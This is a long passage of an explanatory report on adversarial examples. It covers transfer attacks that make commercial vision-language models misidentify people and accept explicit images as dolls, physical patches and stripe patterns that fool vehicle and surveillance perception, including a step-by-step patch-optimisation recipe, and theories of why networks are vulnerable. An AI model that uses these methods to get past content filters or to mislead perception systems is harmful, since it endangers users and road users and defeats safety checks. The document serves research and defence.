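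The first Gemini figure is for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, and the other two are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for historical events come from only eight photographs, so the smaller gaps between models may mean little. The identity results are firmer: hiding who someone is was much easier than making a model identify them as a chosen person. Targeted attacks worked better between people of the same gender, although ten people are too few to say much about this.

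The content-filter tests started with ten explicit pictures that three image generators had all refused to redraw as cartoons. The team altered the pictures to match images of dolls or teddy bears. With dolls as the target, Grok's generator accepted 100% of the requests, OpenAI's 96% and Google's 94%. With teddy bears, the rates were 84%, 92% and 70%. Two commercial nudity detectors, which had flagged the originals with more than 98% confidence on average, rated the altered versions as neutral. In a separate test, Google's generator accepted 86 of 100 requests to depict public figures from altered photographs, after refusing all 100 with the originals.

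The paper's summary gives success rates of 22% to 100% across six models for identity and content-filter attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the attacker's chosen person 22% of the time, and Grok's generator accepted 100% of the pictures altered to match dolls. Because the range covers quite different tasks on different models, it isn't an estimate for any one of them.

The generators accepted the request as if the picture showed something else, but they drew the original subject. The team suggests that the system's request checker relies on the encoder's summary of the image, which the attack changed, while the drawing component also uses the visible content, which the attack left almost intact.

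Some individual cases are more worrying than the averages. The team altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models said in all five trials that it was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. In a shopping test, every model initially preferred an expensive watch to a cheap one, then switched after the team altered the cheap watch's picture to match a Rolex.

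The attacks also failed in some predictable ways. The models read text well, so the attack on the drug picture needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. When the team altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model. At 4/255, almost no attack produced the chosen identity, but that was enough to make most models recommend a rival's smartwatch.

These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can test images privately before using one. If attempts were independent, a 22% success rate would give about a 92% chance of at least one success in ten. They aren't fully independent, because attacks on some photographs fail repeatedly, but a model with a 22% rate still has little protection against a patient attacker.

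### Why honesty training does not help

In these attacks, the image encoder gives the rest of the model a description of a different picture, so even an honest model describes the image incorrectly. Training a model to be honest makes its answers match its internal description more closely, but doesn't make that description match the image. Training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't correct the description either, so if the encoder represents an explicit picture as a doll, a request about that picture looks harmless.

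Zhang, Peetathawatchai, Tramèr and Shafran imagine an attacker who can replace the picture completely, so that the user sees one image and the model receives another. This attacker can only elicit what an honest model would say about the image it receives. For example, no photograph will make a model with access to the news say that Elon Musk died today. But the attacker can show users a headline saying that a billionaire has died, give the model a portrait of Musk, and ask "who is it?" The model will correctly identify Musk in the portrait, but its answer will be false as a reply about the headline. Real adversarial examples can only approximate this swap.

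A model's honesty even makes the attack more useful, because the attack relies on people trusting the model. Rules about what a model may say can block particular attacks, but not reliably. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name anyone in an altered article about a drug arrest. But when given an altered report of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki's death, both models identified him as Musk in every trial, although the article gave Ahn's name.

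The same altered pictures also misled reverse image search, so web search is not a sure remedy either. Shown an original and its altered copy side by side, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT all insisted that the pictures showed different people. More encouragingly, when asked afterwards which picture someone had manipulated, they all chose correctly and pointed to visible noise. The models could find evidence of tampering when told to look for it, but did not use it to answer the original question. They also knew from the second question that one of the two pictures was altered, which a real user would not know.

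### Attacks on recognition and attacks on rules

Some adversarial images are meant to make a model break its rules, for instance by answering a dangerous question, rather than misread a picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* cites several studies in which such images transferred unreliably between models. It contrasts them with attacks on recognition, which it says transfer consistently because models of different designs represent what is in a picture in similar ways.

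Nie and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They passed 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and two open vision-language models, and compared how each model arranged the photographs relative to one another. Some late layers of the larger CLIP model arranged them much as one of the target models did, and matched it more closely than the final layers did. Their attack, which draws on these late layers, succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 29.1% for an earlier attack using the same surrogates. They caution that similar arrangements alone do not guarantee transfer.

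The difference makes sense given what each attack has to achieve. An attack that makes a panda's representation look like a dog's doesn't need to change anything else, because every competent vision-language model already turns that representation into the word "dog". An image meant to make a model break its rules must also push the part that writes text towards an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Each developer trains that part, and its connection to the image encoder, differently, so an image that works on one model may have no effect on another. The attacks on confidence in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* fit this explanation, since they also target something other than the content of the picture and transferred weakly.

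But the difference is one of degree. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports jailbreak attacks that transferred to closed models, including Gemini.

### Models released since the May study

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in the May study, and the attacks still work on the newer versions that researchers have tested. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes an altered photograph of a panda that assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog.

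The most recent large test is by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used five public surrogate models to make adversarial images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and in August 2026 tried them on five recent commercial models. Each model described the altered image and the picture the attacker wanted it to resemble, and GPT-4o judged whether the two descriptions had the same subject. They also ran the same 1,000 pairs of pictures on earlier models, so the results can be compared across generations. The table gives success rates in per cent for their attack and for MPCAttack, an earlier attack.

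| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The GPT-5.6 models resist both attacks better than GPT-5.5 does. Claude Opus 5 is slightly more resistant than its predecessor, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is slightly less resistant than its own. Jia and colleagues chose their attack's settings using the older models, which may explain part of the fall in the right-hand column. Attacks still improved more than models did, since the new attack succeeds more often on every GPT-5.6 model than the old one did on GPT-5.5.

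There appears to be no published transfer test of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the leading public models in early December 2026. They are probably not immune, given the results for the models just before them.

These success rates are not comparable with those of the May study, because that study mostly used half the budget and its identity test required the model to name a particular person. A larger budget makes attacks much more successful. The attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded against six commercial models 47.7% of the time at a budget of 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255.

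Nie and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would help the models resist the attack. High reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70% and did not consistently help Claude Opus 4.8. One would expect this if the error occurs in the image encoder, before reasoning starts. They also asked both models to screen images for violence, sexual content and other unsafe material. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

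Cleaning up the image first helped somewhat more. Jia and colleagues tried six ways, such as compressing or smoothing it, and their attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. They had not adapted the attack to any of them, so an attacker who expected the cleaning could probably do better.

Evidence on model size is thin and mixed. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes a defensive use of transfer, in which teachers alter the pictures in exercises so that AI assistants give a particular wrong answer. Among five GPT models, the smallest versions gave the planted answer more often than the larger ones. But Jia and colleagues succeeded 82.1% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL and 82.3% of the time against the 72-billion-parameter version. A larger vision-language model may have a larger text-writing part but much the same image encoder,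 in which case the extra size would do little against an attack on the encoder.

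## Patches, patterns and altered objects

In the tests on commercial models, the attacker submitted an image file and so controlled every colour value in it. A car or surveillance camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker outside the system can change only what is in front of the lens, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign or shining a light at it.

Faint changes rarely survive being printed and photographed. If neighbouring points on a printed stop sign are alternately 8 steps brighter and 8 steps darker than normal, the changes cancel out when the camera is far enough away that each pixel covers four points. Shadows, glare and the printer's ink also shift colours by far more than 8 steps. Most physical attackers therefore make a visible change to one region or object, where they can use any colours they like. Because these attacks are limited by area instead of by a norm,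 they fall outside the usual formal definition of an adversarial example, and results that assume a norm, including a theorem about detection, do not cover them.

### Making a patch that survives a camera

Write p for the patch, x for a photograph and t for a random choice of position, size, angle and brightness. A(p, x, t) is the photograph with the patch pasted in accordingly. The attacker looks for the patch that maximises

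the average over x and t of log P(target | A(p, x, t)),

where P is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The search goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of photographs and draw a random position, size, angle and brightness for each.
2. Paste the current patch into every photograph with those settings.
3. Compute the gradient of the average for the patch's colour values, leaving the photographs alone.
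4. Move the patch's colours in the direction that raises the average, keep them within the range a printer can produce, and repeat.

Expectation over transformation is a search for a pattern that works well on average across different views. A detail that works from only one angle adds little to the average, so the search tends to discard it. Averaging over surrogate models similarly discards details that work on only one model.

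The photographs used to train the patch also vary, so it works in scenes that its maker has never seen. Brown and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). VGG16, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The banana was still in full view, but the classifier had to give one label for the whole picture, and the sticker provided stronger evidence than the fruit.

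Samuels (2017) reported that researchers from the University of Washington and other schools had made road signs unreadable to vision systems, using images that anyone with a colour printer could produce. In the version of this work published in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves, so the result does not apply directly to any car on sale.

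Later work mostly added to the list of transformations. The designers of an adversarial T-shirt printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people walking in it, and measured how the squares bent. They then bent their candidate patterns the same way during the search. Zheng (2024) points out in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* that a flat patch on a car works poorly from some angles and distances, and instead uses a texture that covers the whole vehicle. Engineers at SwRI, a research institute in Texas, report patterns that need not cover the whole object or face the camera, as long as the camera picks up some part of them.

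### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some physical attacks target measured distance instead of a label. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, which is called the disparity. If the lenses are B metres apart, f is the focal length in pixels and d is the disparity, the distance is

Z = f·B / d.

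This works only if the software has matched the right points. On a surface with identical stripes every p metres, it may match a stripe in one image with that stripe's neighbour in the other. The disparity is then wrong by f·p/Z, and the calculated distance becomes

Z′ = Z · B / (B ± p).

With lenses 0.3 metres apart and a stripe every 10 centimetres, an object 10 metres away would appear to be at 7.5 metres or at 15, depending on the direction of the mismatch. The ratio of apparent to true distance is the same at any range, so if the mismatch that gives 7.5 metres persisted as the object approached, the object would always look a quarter closer than it was.

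*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida announcement, reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of the car closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The announcement does not name the systems, give distances or error sizes, or state whether the vehicle braked, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

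Earlier attacks on stereo cameras cast doubt on the university's description of the vulnerability as previously overlooked. In 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues projected light into stereo cameras to create false obstacles. In *DepthVanish* (2025), Xing, Cao and colleagues used stripes. They found that repeated textures that worked well in digital images did poorly once printed, and that leaving regular gaps between the repeats made them much more effective. Their patches misled two leading stereo networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and a commercial Intel depth camera. The Florida team's contribution seems to be identifying a cause common to old and new methods and developing defences aimed at it.

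*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a test on a moving vehicle. The researchers fitted a ground robot with stereo cameras 0.3 metres apart and 1.8 metres above the road, about as high as on an SUV. They placed two patches 10 metres ahead, one made by ordinary gradient methods and the other found by searching over whole patterns, with features such as repeated blocks and hollow areas. The robot drove to within 2 metres, recording about 144 pairs of images per test. The patterns found by search held up better in difficult conditions. In low light, the depth system's error rate on a standard measure of wrong disparities stayed above 0.4 with these patterns, but was close to zero with the gradient-made patches.

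Whole-vehicle textures can also target stereo vision. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed one that blends the car's measured depth into its surroundings, so that the car seems to be part of the background.

### The patterned Toyota

Flock Safety's cameras, now widespread in the United States, read licence plates and record a vehicle's make, colour, damage and other details. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, spent about a year on noRecognition, a project that generates patterns to defeat such software. His program tests a pattern against a detector, adjusts it if the detector still finds the object, and tries again. Swearingen says its patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors he has tried, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Fast Company Middle East's *AI security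 cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that the project's 31.7 million tests were digital. Swearingen also says that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others, which is the same problem that transfer attacks face.

In August 2026 Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen said this proved that the pattern worked, because the camera saw the car but did not classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released the video.

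The video, which Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described in September, shows a narrower success. Without the wrap, the system was more than 90% confident that the Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to bring confidence below that level. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera missed the car only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them. Carscoops attributes the difficulty to the other cues the system uses, such as the wheels and the car's heat.

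So a Flock camera can miss a car with this pattern over its body and windows, but it is less clear that the pattern was responsible. Neither article mentions a comparison with an ordinary busy design over the same surfaces, and covering the windows may have mattered as much as the optimised pattern. The articles also give no separate result for reading the plate, and one car at one camera cannot show how often the pattern would work in rain, at night or at another angle.

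The accounts also differ on what the camera saves. TechSpot says a patterned car would still appear in the footage, in which case anyone watching would see it immediately. But if Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, there may be no photograph for a person to check.

### Laboratory results and complete vehicles

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on vehicle vision and groups them by the part of the system they affect. Grouping them by what the researchers tested gives a better idea of the danger on the road.

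Many of the tests involved a detector or classifier on its own. A printed patch on a car's bonnet stopped YOLOv3, a common object detector, from finding the car in indoor and outdoor scenes. Sunlight reflected off a round mirror onto a 30 km/h sign caused a classifier to label it 80 km/h. Other tests used a substitute for the vehicle. For example, researchers tried camouflage patterns on a scale model and in a modified version of CARLA, a driving simulator. An attack on automated lane-centring, a feature many cars already have, was closer to real driving. A patch that looked like dirt on the road shifted the detected lane to the left, and the steering followed. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used production software, the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, to study attacks on sign recognition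 and on the detection of the car ahead.

An error in one frame doesn't necessarily change what the vehicle does. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 40 metres before a stop sign in about 2.9 seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 86 frames in that time. If an attack succeeds on 84.8% of frames, as the stop-sign stickers did, about 13 frames still give the right label. Whether the car stops depends on how its software combines the labels, and perhaps on a map that already lists the sign. Once the car reacts, its new position changes the next picture. *Beyond Crash* (2026) therefore argues for judging attacks by how the car drives over time as well as by accuracy on single frames. Researchers have begun to gather such evidence. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) selected 21 papers for *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous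 Vehicles* and traced how an altered input leads to a failure of the whole vehicle.

Some attacks have succeeded against complete machines. Keen Security Lab used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards oncoming traffic, according to Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. The lab had first gained full control of Autopilot's computer, so it had much more information than a passer-by with stickers would, and the software version is long out of date. More recently, heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* reports that researchers at the University of California, Irvine used a patterned umbrella against camera drones that follow a chosen person, drawing them towards the ground, where someone could catch or crash them.

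These results show that perception errors can affect how a vehicle moves, but a success rate measured on photographs still cannot be assumed to hold for cars in traffic.

### Why not just cover the sign?

An obvious objection to this work is that real attackers have simpler means. They could knock over a stop sign, as Gilmer and colleagues suggested, or cover it with a bag. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) lists licence-plate covers and physical barriers alongside AI-generated camouflage as ways to avoid Flock cameras. An attacker with a car may not need to alter any object, since *Beyond Crash* cites work in which one vehicle caused unsafe behaviour in another just by driving in a plausible way.

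The main reply is that covering a sign hides it from human drivers too, so somebody reports it and a road crew fixes it. People can still read a sign with a few stickers on it, so it may stay up for weeks while affecting only automated cars. Covering a sign also can't make a car detect a higher speed limit or an obstacle that isn't there. An attacker could put up a false sign, but human drivers would see that too.

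This reply works only for an attacker who wants to affect machines but not people, or who needs the attack to last. The objection seems right for someone who wants to cause one crash. It also applies to the Toyota, whose wrap was expensive, conspicuous and effective only with the windows covered. It applies less to the journalist Benn Jordan's clear license plate sticker, which, according to Carscoops, confuses the software but leaves the characters readable to people. Researchers and enthusiasts staged all of these attacks, so they are weak evidence of what criminals would choose.

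Rampazzi answers differently, saying that a fence or any other row of evenly spaced objects can produce the same mismatch as the stripes by accident, without an attacker. For that kind of failure, it doesn't matter whether an attacker would have found an easier attack.

### Seeing the patch without seeing the attack

A person can see most patches, unlike faint perturbations, but has no reason to think they are an attack. The road patch looks like dirt, and SwRI says its patterns might pass for colourful art. Gupta and Passerone also describe posters that blend into the road surface but make detectors report objects that do not exist.

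Some physical attacks are hard to see. One uses reflective patches on a road sign that take effect only in a car's headlights at night, so someone inspecting the sign by day would probably find nothing wrong. Another flickers LEDs at a rate that leaves stripes in a camera's image, because the camera records each frame line by line. Its designers say people can't see the effect.

Even when a pattern is obvious, people cannot tell by looking whether it will fool a detector. Anyone would notice the Toyota, but nobody could tell by eye that its pattern failed on the body alone and succeeded when the windows were covered too. The result depends on the detector and has to be tested by running it. A safety driver or police officer is therefore badly placed to recognise an attack, even a highly visible one.

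Software that looks for signs of tampering has a related problem with stripes, because a striped fence can look identical to a striped attack. The University of Florida team avoided having to tell them apart. They modified conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and not choose the wrong match, and they modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no success rates and does not mention attacks designed to get round it.

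## Why small changes can mislead a network

Researchers have proposed that adversarial examples arise from the shape of the function a network computes, from the training images, or from the way a network stores what it has learned. These explanations have different implications for larger models.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the effect worked through earlier, in which thousands of tiny changes with well-chosen signs add up to a large change in a weighted total. Their explanation assumes that images contain very many colour values and that networks respond almost linearly to changes in those values. The second assumption went against earlier speculation that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks was the cause. But engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. For instance,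 the rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the direction given by the signs of the gradient. The network's scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of distances. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than the exact endpoint, so an attacker doesn't have to find tiny isolated pockets of adversarial examples. This also helps explain why the same image can fool several models.

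In one test, when a simple linear classifier misclassified an image that had also fooled a deep network, it chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, the figure was 54.3%. That network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. Every deeper version that resisted attack had a high error rate, even on its training images. Averaging twelve ordinary networks gave little protection, and an attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of digits.

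*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the premise of linearity. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the space of images, but its slope differs between regions. The line from an original image to its attacked version crosses many of these regions, and more than a line in a random direction does. The paper treats this as a refutation, which seems too strong, because a function made of many linear pieces can still be nearly linear if its slope changes little from one piece to the next. The slope does change enough for PGD to improve on a single step. Linearity is therefore an approximation, but it is good enough to explain why a single-step attack works so often.

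A bigger gap is that the explanation shows how an attacker can exploit a network's weights, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

For larger models, what matters here is the number of colour values in the input, not the number of parameters. A bigger network that reads the same images should be about as vulnerable, and one that reads higher-resolution images could be more vulnerable if its weights do not shrink to compensate. Extra capacity could still help indirectly, because a deep network with enough units can keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still separate the classes. A linear model cannot do this, and ordinary training does not encourage it. When Goodfellow and colleagues widened their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and trained it on one-step attacks, its error rate under those attacks was 17.9%, compared with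 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the premise that training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x), over images x with labels y, is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful.

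A made-up example shows why a good classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose measurement A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while measurement B averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A classifier using only A is right 84% of the time, while one using only B is wrong less than once in a million times. If both measurements follow bell curves and vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which is 1 for A and 2,500 for B. A typical cat then scores 1 × 1 + 2,500 × 0.01 = 26. Lowering B by 0.011 while leaving A unchanged reduces the score to −1.5, and the classifier labels the cat a dog.

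The main experiment tested whether real images contain patterns like B:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and make a small targeted attack on the network.
3. Relabel the attacked image with the target class. To a person, the new training set is full of mistakes, such as clear pictures of dogs labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

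The table gives accuracy on those clean test images, in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked images, target chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked images, same target for every image of a class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because if every visible dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would get almost every real dog wrong. The new network could have learned the correct association only from the perturbations. In the random version, the attack may also have shifted some visible features slightly towards the target class, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement in which this accounted for only a small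 part of the accuracy.

The same idea could explain transfer, since networks trained on similar images would pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ordinary attacks on the ResNet-50.

They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that the weakness came from the data rather than the training method.

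Li, Wang and colleagues dispute both results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of the data in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They then measured how much of the accuracy from natural images each version retained. On CIFAR-10, the robust features retained at least 79.1% of it under every method, while the non-robust features retained only 30.7% under the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, non-robust features retained 64.5% when training used labels and 7.4% when it matched altered copies. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. A network trained with labels on the supposedly robust data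 had only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

The low AutoAttack score is the more damaging result because it undermines the claim that cleaning the data is enough. The other results don't contradict the relabelling experiment. Networks trained with labels do use these patterns, which is all an attacker needs to fool them. But the patterns seem to depend on the training task as well as the images. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that non-robust features aren't the only cause. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on those examples could not learn to classify clean images.

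If this explanation is right, size alone should not make a model robust. Training a larger network with the same goal does not discourage it from using patterns that predict labels, and it may learn more of them.

### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about the number of training images, which plays little part in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* or the relabelling work. It uses a simplified model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image is y·θ plus random noise, where θ is a fixed list of d numbers, each about 1 in size. The noise in each value has a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of d.

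A simple classifier multiplies each training image by its label, averages the results to get an estimate w of θ, and returns the sign of w·x. One training image is enough to bring the error rate on clean images below 1%, because the errors in w mostly cancel out across the d values.

An attacker can stop the errors in the weights from cancelling. As in the earlier linear calculation, the best attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After n training images, each weight has an error of about σ/√n, so the attack removes roughly ε·d·σ/√n from a clean score of about d. The attack therefore succeeds until n reaches about ε²σ². Since σ² grows as √d, the number of images needed grows as ε²√d.

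This rough argument covers one classifier, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d images, every method does little better than guessing under attack. The square root of d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Because the formula contains unknown constants, these values indicate how the requirement grows with d but can't tell us how many photographs a real network would need.

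Experiments on real images fit the theory. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of its test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so the failure to generalise was mostly in robustness. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, accuracy on clean images stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

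The main weakness of the argument is that the extra data requirement depends on what the images are like. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second simplified world, in which every value is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and one training image is enough again. Adding a similar step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, also reports that the requirement depends on the distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of natural photographs well enough to calculate the requirement for them.

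On this account, adding parameters without adding training images should bring little improvement, because the CIFAR-10 network already had enough capacity to resist attacks on nearly all its training images.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, conclude instead that small networks cannot fit their training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in a function's output to the L2 distance between the inputs. If this constant is small, a small change to an image cannot change the output much.

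Take n training points with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs cannot explain. The theorem states that, with high probability, every function f in the family whose average squared error on the training points is below σ² by a margin g satisfies

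Lip(f) ≥ C · (g/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C hides a constant and some logarithmic factors. Fitting noisy labels with few parameters thus forces the function to be steep somewhere.

The theorem requires some noise in the labels and parameters that are not astronomically large. It also requires the input distribution to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

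Suppose a function on d-dimensional inputs has Lipschitz constant L, and n inputs are labeled at random, half +1 and half −1. Because the function is nearly constant on most inputs, the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a family of N such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times that, or N·exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite set with log N about equal to p, so a fit is very unlikely if p is well below nd/L². Rearranging shows that fitting the labels requires L to be at least about √(nd/p).

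CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with 50,000 parameters, one per image, √(nd/p) is about 55. It drops to about 12 with 1 million parameters and 3.9 with 10 million, and reaches 1 only at about 154 million. Quadrupling the number of parameters therefore halves the minimum steepness, but because the constant is unknown, these figures can't be read as the slopes of actual networks.

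However, d should probably be the effective dimension of the images, meaning the number of independent ways they vary, rather than 3,072. Natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 40 for ImageNet. If the effective dimension were 30 for CIFAR-10, nd would be only 1.5 million, and many ordinary networks would already have enough parameters.

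They compared the law with MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters. That estimate is roughly right, but the range is too wide for this to be a demanding test.

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call this highly speculative, and it depends on an effective dimension of around 2,000. With the published estimate of 40, multiplying the dimension by the same 14 million images gives about 560 million parameters, which those networks could already match. Bubeck and Sellke give a reason for using a higher dimension, which is that data squeezed into a small region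 can behave as if it had more dimensions. Still, the forecast changes by a factor of about 50 depending on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured reliably.

The isoperimetry assumption is also open to question. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that, for general distributions, a parameter count proportional to n may be enough, with no factor of d. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower bound on steepness that applies to every distribution as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this is only about 1.004, again up to a constant, so the bound barely restricts the network.

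Other limits of the theorem matter less. It uses squared error, but *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extended it to a broad family of losses. It also concerns the fit to training data, whereas people care about robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". Since then, More and colleagues have connected them for arbitrary distributions. Their bound depends on the size of the attack when they consider only functions with small error.

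This explanation has the most direct implication for model size, because it means that a smooth fit is impossible below some number of parameters. A network above that number is not necessarily robust, since the theorem allows for a smooth function but ordinary training may still find a steep one.

### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few of the features are active at once.

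Suppose feature i has direction vᵢ, a list of numbers with length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ. The layer's output is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j,

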